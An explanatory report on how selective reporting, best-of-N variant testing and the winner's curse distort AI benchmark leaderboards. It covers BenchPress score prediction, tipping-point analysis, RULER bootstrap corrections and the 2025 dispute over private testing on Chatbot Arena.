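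To measure accuracy, Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid half of each model's known scores at random and predicted them from everything else. The median error was 4.6 points, compared with 10 to 11 points for guessing each benchmark's average. BenchPress also put two models in the right order on a benchmark 92.1% of the time when their true scores were at least 5 points apart, and 83.8% of the time when the analysis included closer pairs.

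A harder test used 27 models that came out between early 2025 and the release of GPT-5.1. For each one, the researchers fitted BenchPress only to earlier models, revealed a few of the new model's scores and predicted the rest. The median error was 9.2 points with one score revealed, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten.

The last figure overstates the method's accuracy because the researchers counted each revealed score as a prediction with no error. Grok 3 Beta had only 21 scores, so revealing ten made nearly half its errors zero, and its median error fell to 0.5 points. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had 79 scores, the median error with ten revealed was 5.7 points. The results with one and five revealed scores are less distorted, and they still show that a few scores can predict a new model's other scores fairly well.

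The method has also continued to work as the matrix has grown. By August 26, 2026, the raw matrix contained 283 models and 712 benchmarks, but a smaller share of its cells, about 4.3%, had scores. After the same filtering, the median error was 4.4 points.

### Whether prediction repairs selective reporting

Each of these tests hides a published score, because the researchers need a known answer to check the prediction against. The tests therefore do not show how well BenchPress predicts scores that developers withheld. *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* (2026) tests another completion method on benchmark scores and has the same limit. It notes that naturally missing entries cannot be used as the correct answers.

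Zeng and Papailiopoulos acknowledge a related problem, which they call structured missingness. The mathematical guarantees for matrix completion assume that every cell is equally likely to hold a score, but scores are concentrated on popular models and benchmarks. They accept this because they want to predict only roughly how a model will perform. Selective reporting is a more serious problem for prediction because it leaves scores "missing not at random", meaning that whether a score is missing depends on the score itself.

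In the five-benchmark example, two models provide too little data to estimate the u's and v's, but the adjustments for model and benchmark are enough to show the error. A beats B by an average of 1.33 points on the published benchmarks, so the natural prediction is the same margin on the other two. This gives A predicted scores of 66.3 and 65.3, when its true scores are 50 and 45. A's completed average is 71.3, which is further from the truth than the 70.8 that came from copying B's scores.

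BenchPress has the same weakness because it calculates each model's general strength from that model's published scores. If a developer publishes only good results, the model's adjustment is too high, which inflates the predictions for all its missing scores. Similarly, if several developers withhold poor scores on a benchmark, its published average and adjustment can be too high, which raises the predictions for every model missing a score on it.

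Predicting the missing scores can correct part of this distortion. Suppose a developer gets five poor results on web-search benchmarks and publishes two of them. Those two will lower the predictions for the other three, and the average that includes the predictions will be roughly right. If the developer omits all five, the only evidence of the weakness will be whatever shows up in other kinds of task. Prediction therefore corrects for omitted results that the published scores could have predicted, but not for results that were worse than those scores would suggest, which are the ones a developer has most reason to omit.

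A rough calculation shows how large this bias could be. If prediction errors followed a bell curve, a median error of 4.6 points would mean a standard deviation of about 6.8 points. A developer that published only the scores that beat their predictions would leave out scores averaging about 5.4 points below prediction. If it left out only the tenth of scores that fell furthest below prediction, those would average about 12 points below. The real errors include more extreme values than a bell curve would, so the 12-point figure may be too low.

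BenchPress can also estimate how reliable each prediction is, based on how much different methods disagree and how many related scores are available. For the 20% of hidden scores whose predictions it rated most reliable, the median error was 1.8 points. A reader can therefore get a useful estimate of some omitted scores without paying to run the tests. But the reliability ratings, like the predictions, are based on published scores. A high rating means that comparable published scores usually fit the pattern, and a developer may have omitted a score because it didn't fit.

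A predicted score is most useful when it is unfavourable to the developer that didn't report the real one. If BenchPress predicted 60 for A on the fourth benchmark, where B scored 65, a reader could reasonably conclude that A trails, because hiding bad results would tend to make the prediction too high. For the same reason, a prediction that A leads by 5 points would be much weaker evidence that A is ahead.

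### A check using scores that arrive later

Outside testers eventually supply some of the missing scores. An analyst could then make the test for selective reporting proposed earlier more precise by comparing each omitted score with the one that the published scores predict.

An analyst would first fit BenchPress to the matrix as it stood shortly after a model's release, then subtract each prediction from the score that outside testers later filled in. If developers tend to hide disappointing results, these later scores should fall further below their predictions than the scores that developers reported do.

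The comparison with reported benchmarks is necessary because outside testers may get lower scores than developers on every benchmark. In the GPQA Diamond comparison described earlier, developers' figures averaged about a point higher than Epoch AI's. For the reported benchmarks, the analyst should hide the developer's figure, predict it, and compare the prediction with an outside tester's score. The same difference in testing methods would then affect both the reported and the unreported benchmarks.

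The late scores should come from organisers who test every available model, because those who pick models individually might prefer ones that look suspicious or are popular. The analyst should also exclude benchmarks that didn't exist when the developer made its announcement, since nobody chose to omit them.

Much of the material for this check already exists. Zeng and Papailiopoulos record the source of every score and have released versions of their matrix from May and August 2026. Given the spread of errors estimated above, 100 late scores would be enough to detect an average shortfall of about 1.4 points if the scores were independent. In practice the analyst would need more, because several scores would belong to the same model.

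A simulation could estimate the harm from selective reporting without waiting for developers to publish missing scores. HELM, a leaderboard whose organisers run the tests themselves, has a suitable matrix of 9,776 scores for 83 models on 207 benchmarks. BenchPress predicts randomly hidden HELM scores with a median error of 2.9 points. An analyst could instead hide each model's most disappointing scores and measure how far the predictions exceed them. This would show how vulnerable BenchPress is to selective reporting, but not how developers behave.

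### Composite indices

Many readers want one number for each model rather than a completed table. The Epoch Capabilities Index provides one by combining 41 benchmarks. Epoch AI estimates how capable a model would have to be to get the scores it has, given how hard those benchmarks are, and doesn't fill in missing scores.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the approach on 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, a matrix about 19% full. The expected score depends on the model's capability C, the benchmark's difficulty D and a slope α:

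expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise as capability increases. A computer estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. Models tested on several benchmarks link those benchmarks to one another, so two models can get comparable ratings even if they have no benchmark in common, just as Arena can rate two models it has never paired.

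Unlike a simple average, this calculation accounts for the difficulty of each benchmark, so a model tested only on easy ones gains no advantage from its high scores. But it doesn't correct for a developer leaving out the benchmarks on which its model did unusually badly for its level.

In Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, on a scale that sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A model with a capability of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while one at 150 should score 59% and 72%. A model might score 59% on WeirdML, which suggests a capability of 150, but 25% on ARC-AGI, which suggests 140. If its developer publishes only the WeirdML score, the estimate will be close to 150, whereas both scores together would put it between 140 and 150.

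Epoch AI rates a model only if it has at least four scores between 10% and 90%, after adjusting for guessing. It gives each rating a range that should contain the true value with 90% probability, and the range is generally wider when there are fewer scores. The calculation treats missing scores as uninformative, so the range accounts for chance but not for selective reporting. If the published scores make a model look better than it is, the whole range will be too high.

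Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may cherry-pick results. To reduce the effect, it runs its own tests and collects scores from independent leaderboards, which report results whether they are good or bad. It took developers' figures mainly for a set of older benchmarks, so cherry-picking should affect recent models less. Using independent scores is a better remedy than a more sophisticated formula because it adds results that the developer didn't select. It works less well for a model that outsiders have barely tested, and the four-score rule doesn't require any of the scores to be independent.

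When results are combined into a single number, different developers also benefit from leaving out different benchmarks. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified than their general capability would predict, and that several did worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. Leaving out image benchmarks would raise Claude's index, and leaving out coding benchmarks would raise Gemini's. A developer could also gain by reporting several similar tests in its strongest field, since splitting a benchmark into two roughly doubles its weight in this kind of calculation.

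One developer's omissions can also affect other developers' ratings. If only models that did well on a benchmark have scores there, the benchmark will look easier than it is, and an average result from a more open developer will count for less. Even small biases of this kind can matter. In the 2025 data, the ten best models were within about 0.2 units of each other, equal to about four months of progress at the 0.55 units a year by which the best models were improving.

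### How large a hidden shortfall would reverse the ranking

Medical researchers face a similar problem when patients drop out of a trial, perhaps because the treatment isn't working. The National Research Council's *The Prevention and Treatment of Missing Data in Clinical Trials* (2010) urges researchers to do a sensitivity analysis, recalculating the result under different assumptions about the missing data. In one simple version, researchers predict the missing values from the observed data, then lower every prediction by the same amount, called delta. A delta of zero assumes that the missing patients did as well as predicted.

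The delta at which the conclusion changes is the tipping point. *Statistical analysis plan for the COMPARE trial*, written for a trial of speech therapies, commits the researchers to calling the trial equivocal if plausible values of delta would overturn the result.

A similar calculation works for AI models. If only one developer has left blanks, the tipping point is:

tipping point = lead after filling the blanks / share of that model's scores that are missing

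In the five-benchmark example, predicting A's missing scores gave it an average of 71.3 against B's 70. The lead is 1.33 points and 40% of A's scores are missing, so the tipping point is 1.33 / 0.4 = 3.3 points. If A's two missing scores fall short of their predictions by more than that on average, B is ahead. A shortfall of 5 points would lower A's average to 69.3, and 10 points would lower it to 67.3. The true shortfall is 18.3 points, which lowers A's average to 64.

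A reader has to judge whether the tipping point of 3.3 points is plausible. It is less than BenchPress's typical error on randomly hidden scores, and less than the 5.4 points that could result if a developer published only better-than-predicted results. A's lead is therefore too fragile to support a ranking. If the tipping point had been 30 points, a reader could be fairly confident that A was better despite the missing scores.

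Medical studies also show how to use evidence to judge whether assumptions about missing data are plausible. *A pragmatic workflow for handling missing PROM data in registry studies* compares treatments in a simulated example, using patients' ratings of their own health. The apparent benefit would disappear if the missing patients in the treatment group had done 7.2 points worse than predicted. Patients who did and didn't respond already differed by the equivalent of 4 to 6 points in their recorded characteristics, so the researchers considered a further hidden difference of 7.2 points at the edge of what was plausible. A difference of about 4.7 points would be enough to make the result statistically insignificant. For AI models, scores that outside testers add later could help establish a plausible range by showing how far omitted results have fallen below predictions in the past.

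Usually both developers have left blanks, so each model needs its own delta. *Bounding causal effects with an unknown mixture of informative and non-informative missingness* describes handling several unknowns by fixing all but one and solving for the last. A's lead over B shrinks by A's missing share times A's delta, and grows by B's missing share times B's delta. If both developers omit 40% of their scores and both sets fall 10 points short of the predictions, the errors cancel and the order stays the same. If A's developer omits 40% and B's omits 10%, the same shortfall lowers A's average by 4 points and B's by only 1, so A stays ahead only if it led by more than 3 points with the predicted scores filled in.

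## Testing many versions and publishing the best score

Readers can do a tipping-point calculation only if they can see that a score is missing. In best-of-N selection, a developer tests N variants of a model and publishes only the highest score. With ten variants, the other nine never get a row in the score matrix, so it has no blank cell. The published score also tends to be too high, even if the test was fair and the developer reported the result accurately.

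### How far the best score exceeds the average

A measured score is the sum of two parts:

measured score = true score + noise

The true score is what the variant would get with unlimited votes or questions, and the noise is the error from using a limited number. For a single variant, the noise is as likely to be positive as negative, so the score is right on average. But a developer that picks the highest of several scores tends to pick one with positive noise.

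Economists call this the winner's curse. The name comes from auctions for oil leases, where the company that most overestimates a lease's value tends to win. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the same problem for anyone who ranks options by uncertain estimates of their value.

To work out the size of the effect, suppose that the variants' measured scores are independent draws from one bell curve. The expected highest score is then:

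expected highest score = average + spread × f(N)

The spread is the standard deviation of the measured scores, and the factor f(N) depends only on the number of variants. The highest of N scores falls below a given level only if all N scores do. If each score has a probability p of falling below it, the probability that all of them do is p^N. For 27 variants, this reaches one half when p is about 0.975, which corresponds to a level 1.95 standard deviations above the average. That is the median of the highest score, and its mean is slightly higher, at 2.00. The exact formula for the mean is:

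f(N) = ∫ x · N · φ(x) · Φ(x)^(N−1) dx

Here φ(x) is the height of the standard bell curve at x, and Φ(x) is the share of the curve below x. A computer can evaluate the integral, but Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give a shortcut that needs only a calculator:

f(N) ≈ (0.2069 × ln(ln N) + 0.942)^4

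The factor is 0.56 for two variants, 1.54 for 10, 2.00 for 27 and 2.25 for 50. It grows slowly, reaching 3 only at about 450 variants, so most of the benefit comes from the first ten or so.

Noise that all the variants share doesn't help the developer choose a flattering score. For example, an error in the rating of a common opponent moves every variant's score by about the same amount.

### Worked numbers for Arena

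Suppose a variant on Arena receives 3,000 votes against equally strong opponents with accurate ratings. Its win rate has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 3,000), or 0.91 percentage points. Near even odds, each percentage point is worth about 6.95 points of Arena score, so the standard error of the rating is about 6.3 points. Singh and colleagues derive the general rule that the rating's standard error is 347 divided by the square root of the number of votes.

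The table shows how far the highest score should exceed the average. The last two columns assume that the variants' true scores differ, with a standard deviation of 25 points.

| Variants tested | f(N) | Gain, identical variants, 1,000 votes each | Gain, identical variants, 3,000 votes each | Gain, different variants, 3,000 votes each | Luck included in that gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6.2 | 3.6 | 14.6 | 0.9 |
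| 10 | 1.54 | 16.9 | 9.8 | 39.7 | 2.4 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22.0 | 12.7 | 51.5 | 3.1 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 24.7 | 14.3 | 58.0 | 3.5 |

Meta had 27 private variants on Arena before Llama 4. A developer that tested the same model 27 times and published only the best score would gain about 13 points by luck. The gain would be 22 points with 1,000 votes per variant, the minimum for a settled rating under Arena's April 2026 rules. By comparison, only 8 points separated the first and second companies on Arena in March 2026.

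Other estimates of the effect of luck differ somewhat. Singh and colleagues use √(2 ln N) in place of f(N), which gives 17.7 points for 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes each. *Gaussian Extreme Values* (Nobel, 2023) gives that expression as an upper limit on the expected maximum, and the exact figure is 14.3 points. Arena estimated the gain at about 11 points.

Singh and colleagues also tried a small version of this on the real site. In March 2025 they entered two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model, without telling Arena that they were the same. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them, which shows that chance alone can shift a model's rank by several places. The uncertainty ranges were about 20 points either side of each score. If those are the usual 95% ranges, two identical models should differ by about 12 points on average,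 so a 17-point difference is unremarkable.

### Luck and real differences between variants

Developers normally test variants that differ in their training or settings, and some really are better than others. If true scores have a standard deviation of 25 points, the spread of measured scores is:

√(25² + 6.3²) = 25.8

The best of 27 should then exceed the average by 2.00 × 25.8, or about 52 points. Real differences and noise contribute to that gain in proportion to their variances (the squares of their standard deviations). Noise makes up 6.3² / 25.8², or 6%, of the total variance, so only about 3 of the 52 points are luck. The chosen variant is about 48 points better than the average one at winning Arena votes.

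The figure of 25 is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. With a standard deviation of 10 points, the total gain would be 24 points, of which 7 would be luck.

What counts as an error depends on what the score is for. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, who study companies choosing between versions of a product, distinguish three quantities. In the 27-variant example they are:

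- **Selective winner's curse:** the winner's measured score minus its own true score, here 3.1 points.
- **Global winner's curse:** the winner's measured score minus the true score of the best variant, here 1.6 points.
- **Regret:** the true score of the best variant minus the winner's true score, here 1.5 points.

Regret always equals the selective curse minus the global curse. A developer deciding what to release mainly wants low regret, and Arena's votes keep it low in this example. A leaderboard reader needs the published score to match the model's true score, so the selective curse matters more to them. If all 27 variants are identical, the developer has no regret because every choice is equally good, but the published score is still 12.7 points too high.

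The inflation from luck shrinks as new votes arrive, at a rate that depends on whether the site keeps counting the old ones. If it counts only votes cast after the developer made its choice, the inflation disappears immediately. If it pools old and new votes, the original 3,000 continue to inflate the rating. For identical variants, 2,000 new votes would then reduce the expected inflation from 12.7 points to 7.6, and it would take about 35,000 to bring it below one point. In 2025 Arena announced plans to mark scores as provisional until they had 2,000 new votes if the developer had tested more than 10 models in parallel before release.

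Collecting more votes would not remove the other 48 points, because they reflect a real preference among Arena's voters. In *Feedback on Figure 7*, a response to Singh and colleagues, Arena's organisers argue that this is not a problem, since "helping select the best model is part of a benchmark's job". Voters do benefit if the developer releases the variant they preferred. But if it releases a different one under the same name, the score describes a model that users don't have.

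The advantage may also be confined to Arena. Suppose the correlation between variants' true Arena scores and their true scores on a coding benchmark is 0.3. The chosen variant is about 1.9 standard deviations above average on Arena, so it should be only about 0.6 standard deviations above average on coding. If the correlation were negative, the chosen variant should be below average on coding.

In Singh and colleagues' training experiment, Arena data raised win rates on ArenaHard but didn't improve accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Accuracy was 66.5% with no Arena data, 64.4% with 30% and 65.9% with 70%. This is indirect evidence, because the researchers trained models on Arena data instead of choosing between finished variants. ArenaHard also uses a language model as the judge, so its win rates may not reflect human votes.

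Best-of-N selection also makes comparisons between developers unfair. Suppose two developers have equally good sets of variants, but one tests 27 on Arena and the other enters a single variant picked at random. The first should score about 52 points higher, equivalent to winning 57% of votes. For someone who shares the preferences of Arena's voters, most of that lead reflects a real difference between the two released models, but it doesn't show that the first developer is better at building models.

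### The winner's curse on a public leaderboard

Even if every developer submits just one model, the top score on a large leaderboard is the highest of many noisy scores. The noise on a fixed benchmark comes partly from its limited number of tasks, since a model might have scored higher or lower on a different set of equally suitable tasks. For example, a score of 79.2% on 500 tasks has a standard error of about 1.8 points.

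The formula for identical variants would greatly overstate the effect on SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks and had 173 entries in February 2026. If the entries were equally good and had independent noise, the leader's score would be about 4.9 points too high. But most entries are too weak to compete for first place, and their noise is partly shared because they all attempted the same tasks. If the benchmark happens to contain many easy tasks, every score rises.

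Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimate the inflation in a way that allows for both problems. (SOTA stands for "state of the art".) Their method, the m-out-of-N bootstrap, repeatedly draws random samples from a benchmark's own tasks. N here is the number of tasks in the benchmark, and m is the smaller number in each sample. For SWE-bench Verified it works as follows:

1. Make a table with a row for each of the 500 tasks and a column for each of the 173 entries, recording which tasks each entry solved.
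2. Draw 268 rows at random, allowing the same row to come up more than once. Keep each row whole, so that every entry faces the same tasks.
3. Score and rank the entries on this sample. Take the winner's score on the sample and subtract the same entry's score on all 500 tasks.
4. Repeat this 5,000 times and average the differences.
5. Multiply the average by √(268/500), or 0.73, because a sample of 268 tasks is noisier than the full benchmark.

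The result is the amount to subtract from the leader's score. This approach uses scores on the full benchmark in place of the models' unknown true scores, and scores on each sample in place of benchmark scores. For example, if sample winners tend to score 1.5 points higher on the sample than on the full benchmark, the real leader's score is probably about 1.1 points too high. The same calculation gives a correction for second place, third place and so on.

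The usual bootstrap would draw 500 rows each time. It tends to underestimate the inflation because it treats the gaps between observed scores as real even when they arose by chance. Smaller samples are noisier, so closely matched entries change places more easily. Samples that are too small tend to overestimate the inflation because they also blur real differences. Xu and colleagues chose m = N^0.9, rounded down, before looking at the results. This gave a smaller correction for first place than any of the five smaller sample sizes they tried, in all 14 benchmarks.

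### How much the leaders' scores shrink

Xu and colleagues call their output the Rank Uncertainty and Leaderboard Evaluation Report (RULER). It lists corrected scores and how often each entry finishes at each rank across the 5,000 samples. They use these frequencies to give each entry an interval containing at least 80% of its ranks. Entries belong to the same tier if all their intervals share at least one rank.

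Across the 14 benchmarks, the corrections for first place range from 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points, and seven are larger than 1 point. In 12 benchmarks, the top tier contains more than one entry. The table shows six of them.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Entries | Leader's score (%) | Corrected score (%) | Entries in top tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.20 | 78.30 | 13 |
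| SWE-bench Pro | 395 | 14 | 44.30 | 43.43 | 4 |
| LiveBench, instruction following | 50 | 81 | 86.78 | 82.93 | 19 |
| Tau2-Bench, airline customer service | 50 | 7 | 69.00 | 65.93 | 5 |
| Tau2-Bench, telecom customer service | 114 | 7 | 98.25 | 98.07 | 1 |
| WildBench | 988 | 63 | 79.81 | 79.71 | 2 |

The two largest corrections are for benchmarks with only 50 tasks. For closely matched models, the inflation shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes about four times as many tasks. Xu and colleagues estimate that SWE-bench Verified would need about 2,500 tasks to reduce the expected inflation to half a point.

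The correction for SWE-bench Verified is 0.9 points. This is the average of the corrections for first and second place, because two entries tied for first. The correction for first place alone is 1.12 points. The tied entries finished first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the samples and the third-place entry in 26.4%, so the data barely distinguish the top three.

The tiers are less reliable than the corrections. The 500 tasks come from only 12 software projects, and a model that suits one project may do well on all of that project's tasks. When Xu and colleagues let results on tasks from the same project vary together, the correction for first place hardly changed, at 1.16 points, but the top tier shrank from 13 entries to 4. When they kept the original method but used intervals that contain 95% of an entry's ranks, the top tier grew from 13 entries to 24.

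Three of the top seven entries use the same model, Claude 4.5 Opus, with different software for finding and editing code, so that model had several chances at first place. This resembles best-of-N selection, except that the attempts are public, so the bootstrap can account for them.

During 2025 the top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times, by a median of 0.8 points. Seven of these increases were smaller than the estimated 0.9-point inflation in the leaders' current scores. Xu and colleagues conclude that a developer claiming a record should lead by more than the estimated inflation. That is sensible, but the seven records weren't necessarily just luck. Each previous record was also the best of many scores and probably inflated, so some of the inflation cancels out in the difference. Several small increases can also add up to an improvement too large to be due to chance.

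### Tests of the correction

To test the method, Xu and colleagues randomly split each benchmark's tasks in half 200 times. Each time, they used one half to choose the leader and calculate its correction, and the other half to score the leader again. Luck in the first half doesn't carry over to the second, so the second score is a fair estimate of the model's true performance.

Before correction, the leaders scored an average of 2.38 points higher across the 14 benchmarks on the half of the tasks used to select them than on the other half. The correction reduced the average error to 0.73 points. On SWE-bench Verified, the error fell from 1.96 points to 0.18. Both averages are larger than they would be for full benchmarks, because scores on half the tasks are noisier.

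The method worked less well on the benchmarks with 50 tasks, where each half had only 25. On LiveBench's instruction-following tasks, the leader's score was still 3.2 points too high after correction. On the airline tasks, the method overcorrected and left the leader's score 1.6 points too low.

The researchers also simulated 100 benchmarks resembling SWE-bench Verified, so that they knew each model's true score. The correction reduced the leader's average inflation from 1.41 points to 0.21. But the typical error in the leader's score (the root mean square) fell only from 1.97 points to 1.55, so a particular leader's corrected score can still be well above or below its true score.

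The method can also penalise a leader that is clearly ahead. In a simulated contest between two models whose true scores were 10 points apart, the real inflation was less than 0.01 points, but the method subtracted 0.18 points. Berman and colleagues found a similar trade-off in their simulations, where no method was best in every situation. Uncorrected scores worked best when the options differed greatly. When the options were similar, choosing the winner on one part of the data and measuring it on another worked better.

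### Why private variants escape the correction

The bootstrap works from a table of published entries. If a developer tested 27 variants and listed one, the table contains one column for that developer, and the bootstrap samples can't reproduce the choice among all 27. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that selective reporting can add bias that their method doesn't measure.

A better formula wouldn't solve this. Suppose two developers each have a model rated 1500 on Arena after 3,000 votes, with the same record of wins and losses. One tested a single model, while the other tested 27 identical copies and published the highest-scoring one. The first score needs no correction for private selection, but the second is probably about 13 points too high. Since the public data are the same for both, any method that uses only those data must give both models the same score.

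Repeated runs on a fixed benchmark create the same problem, because identical runs can give different scores. If the standard deviation between runs is 1 point, a developer that publishes the best of 27 runs will overstate the model's average by about 2 points. RULER takes the published answers as given, so it doesn't account for chance variation between runs.

Knowing the number of variants and the number of votes for each would be enough to put an upper limit on how much luck is expected to add to the best score. Luck adds the most when all the variants are equally good, so for 27 variants with 3,000 votes each, its expected contribution is at most about 13 points. The number of variants must include those whose tests the developer stopped early. Otherwise, the developer could abandon variants that started badly and report only the few tests it completed.

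An analyst who had every variant's score could estimate more precisely how much luck raised the best one. Suppose the 27 scores average 1450 with a standard deviation of 25.8, and the best is 1502. Noise should account for a standard deviation of only 6.3, or 6% of the variance. The analyst would therefore reduce the best variant's 52-point lead over the average by 6%, to get a corrected score of about 1499. If the scores had a standard deviation of only 6.3, noise alone would explain the differences between them, and the best estimate for every variant would be the average.

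On a fixed benchmark, all the variants attempt the same tasks, so the analyst would need each variant's result on each task. The analyst could then add a column for each private variant to the bootstrap table. In each sample, the analyst would pick each developer's best variant and then rank the developers, to correct for both stages of selection. The developer would also need to disclose how it chose the variant to publish, because there may be little inflation to correct if it chose on cost or safety instead of the score.

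Retesting the chosen variant can remove the boost its score got from luck without any of these disclosures, provided that the published score uses only the new votes or tasks. But the retest doesn't reveal how many variants the developer tried, which readers would need to know to compare that developer fairly with one that entered a single model.

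## The dispute over private testing on Chatbot Arena

Private testing on Chatbot Arena became a public controversy in April 2025. Early that month, the highly ranked version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick turned out not to be the version Meta had released for download. At the end of the month, Singh and colleagues published *The Leaderboard Illusion*, which argued that a few large developers could test many variants privately and publish only the best score. Arena rejected much of the study but changed some of its own rules.

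### The Llama 4 Maverick episode

Meta's entry, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, reached second place on the leaderboard. On 8 April, Arena answered users' questions about it in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced. Arena wrote that Meta should have made this version's customisation clearer and had interpreted the rules differently from what Arena expected. Arena also released the results of more than 2,000 battles (contests between two models' answers) and promised to add the downloadable version of Maverick as a separate entry and tighten its policy.

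A developer can tailor a model to Arena without making it more useful elsewhere. Willison (2025) notes in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that voters there tend to favour bulleted lists and answers of a particular length.

The mismatch between the two versions of Maverick would have misled readers even if Meta had tested only one variant. The remedy was to rate the version that people could download, since collecting more votes on the experimental version would only have measured the wrong model more precisely. Best-of-N selection is a separate problem that can arise even when the ranked and released models are identical.

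### How the researchers counted private variants

Singh and colleagues used data on about 2 million battles, covering 243 models from 42 developers. Most of the data came from records that Arena had published or had shared with Cohere, the AI company where several of the researchers worked. Arena appears to remove battles involving private variants before releasing records, so the researchers had to find those variants on the live site.

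From January to March 2025, the researchers ran a script that collected 5,864 battles, at about 150 a day. The script asked the anonymous models who they were and who had trained them. If an unlisted model consistently named a developer, the researchers attributed the model to that developer. The script voted only for ties to avoid disturbing the rankings. Arena also discards votes from conversations in which a model reveals its identity.

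On the main leaderboard, the script found 27 private variants from Meta, 10 from Google and 7 from Amazon. It also found 4 from Cohere, which the researchers had entered for their own experiments, and one or two from each of several other developers, but none from academic groups. A smaller search of Arena's leaderboard for models that interpret images found another 16 from Meta, bringing Meta's total to 43.

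Models' statements about their own identity are unreliable. Some of Arena's own experimental systems gave responses identifying them as ChatGPT or a Google model, and the researchers had to reassign them. But the evidence for most of Meta's variants is strong. Of the 27 on the main leaderboard, 20 gave at least eight responses each identifying them as Meta's. The other seven, all labelled "unicorn-engine" with a number, gave only one to four. Arena knows the true number and did not dispute the figure of 27 in its published reply.

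The counts are probably too low, because a script that samples 150 battles a day can miss a variant that rarely appears. In its reply, Arena counted nine pre-release Cohere models since the start of 2025, including image models, whereas the script found six. Arena counted over a longer period, which may explain some of the difference.

The script could count the variants but had no access to their scores, so the study does not show that Meta published the highest-scoring one. The count also does not show how many of the 27 were candidates for Meta's public entry. Meta had the opportunity and a strong incentive to select the best score, but direct evidence that it did so would require the other variants' ratings, which Arena shares only with the developer.

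The researchers also point to rapid changes at the top of the leaderboard. Google took first place on 14 November 2024, OpenAI took it on 20 November, and Google regained it with a different version of its model on 21 November. The researchers argue that a developer is unlikely to take first place twice in a week unless it is testing several variants at once. This is plausible, but the rapid changes are evidence of parallel testing, not of hidden scores.

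### The researchers' ties to Cohere

Cohere competes with the developers that the study criticises. The paper, as Willison quotes it, discloses that some of its authors had submitted Cohere models to Arena and that this experience prompted the study. They had noticed that Arena seemed to show one of their models, Aya Expanse, less often than proprietary ones. When they asked Arena about this in November 2024, they learned that some developers were testing multiple variants privately. Other authors came from universities and from the Allen Institute for AI, which also develops models.

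Cohere could benefit from rules that limit its larger rivals, so the study deserves a careful check. This conflict of interest matters little for the count of Meta's variants, because Arena could easily have corrected an error, but it matters more for results that depend on assumptions the researchers chose, such as their simulations. Arena also had an interest in the outcome because it was defending its own procedures.

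### The live tests

Singh and colleagues ran two tests on the real site. In the first, described earlier, identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. Arena objected that the paper had left out the uncertainty ranges. Arena's own figures were 1069 ± 27 and 1054 ± about 20, so the gap was again small relative to the uncertainty.

Arena also argued that the test gave no evidence that the copies' rankings would differ. Singh and colleagues measured the difference in rank by counting the models whose scores fell between those of the two copies. But Arena's official ranks also account for uncertainty, so one model outranks another only if their uncertainty ranges do not overlap.

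Even under Arena's method, identical models can get different ranks. Suppose a third model has a range from 1080 to 1110. It outranks the copy at 1054, whose range ends at about 1074, but not the copy at 1069, whose range extends to 1096. Whether anything like this happened in the test depends on the ranges of the nearby models.

In the second test, the researchers entered two different variants of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B. Cohere had rated both as strong candidates for release after internal tests, in which each did slightly better on different benchmarks. The variants scored 1097 and 1059, and nine other models ranked between them.

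The available accounts of this test do not give uncertainty ranges. If each variant's 95% range were as wide as the one Arena gives for the smaller model, the 38-point gap would be about 2.2 standard errors. Two equally appealing variants would show a gap that large only about 3% of the time, so these two probably did differ in how well they appealed to voters. Publishing the better one would give a developer a score 19 points higher than it would get on average by picking at random. This is evidence that choosing between two serious candidates can matter, but it comes from only one pair.

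### The simulated gain

The study's most disputed number, a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants, came from a simulation. The researchers drew variants' scores from a bell curve centred on 1200, picked the highest, and repeated this 100 times for each number of variants. The main text reported the 100-point gain, but an appendix gave 50 points for 20 variants. The two figures can't describe the same simulation, because testing more variants should produce a larger gain.

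The expected-maximum formula from the previous section shows how much the assumptions would have to differ. A gain of 100 points from 10 variants requires a standard deviation of about 65 points among the variants' scores, while a gain of 50 points from 20 variants requires only about 27 points.

The version of the study presented at the NeurIPS 2025 machine learning conference does not resolve the discrepancy. Its abstract gives no gain in points, and the slides by Singh, Nan and colleagues omit this simulation but keep the live tests. So neither figure is a sound estimate of how much private testing helped Meta or any other developer.

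The two scores in the second live test were 38 points apart, which gives a standard deviation of about 27. That matches the appendix's figure, but one pair of scores is not enough to establish the true spread. Even if the true standard deviation were only 12 points, two scores would differ by at least 38 about one time in 40. Variants of a Cohere model may also differ by more or less than Meta's variants did.

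The slides also retain a second simulation, in which one developer has better models on average but submits only one, while a weaker developer tests several and publishes the best. The weaker developer can rank higher. This result follows from the mathematics of selection and does not depend on the disputed gain, but how often it happens depends on how much the variants differ and how far apart the developers are in average model quality.

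### Arena's reply

Arena published a point-by-point response, and said it was working with the researchers to amend the paper. The main disagreements were as follows.

| Subject | Singh and colleagues | Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from private testing | About 100 points in the disputed simulation | About 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking as new votes arrive |
| Identical copies | Scores 17 points apart | Overlapping uncertainty ranges |
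| Who could test privately | A few preferred developers | Any developer, as far as capacity allowed |
| Whether the policy was public | Undisclosed | Published on 1 March 2024 |
| Share of open models | 8.8% of the leaderboard | 40.9% of the leaderboard |
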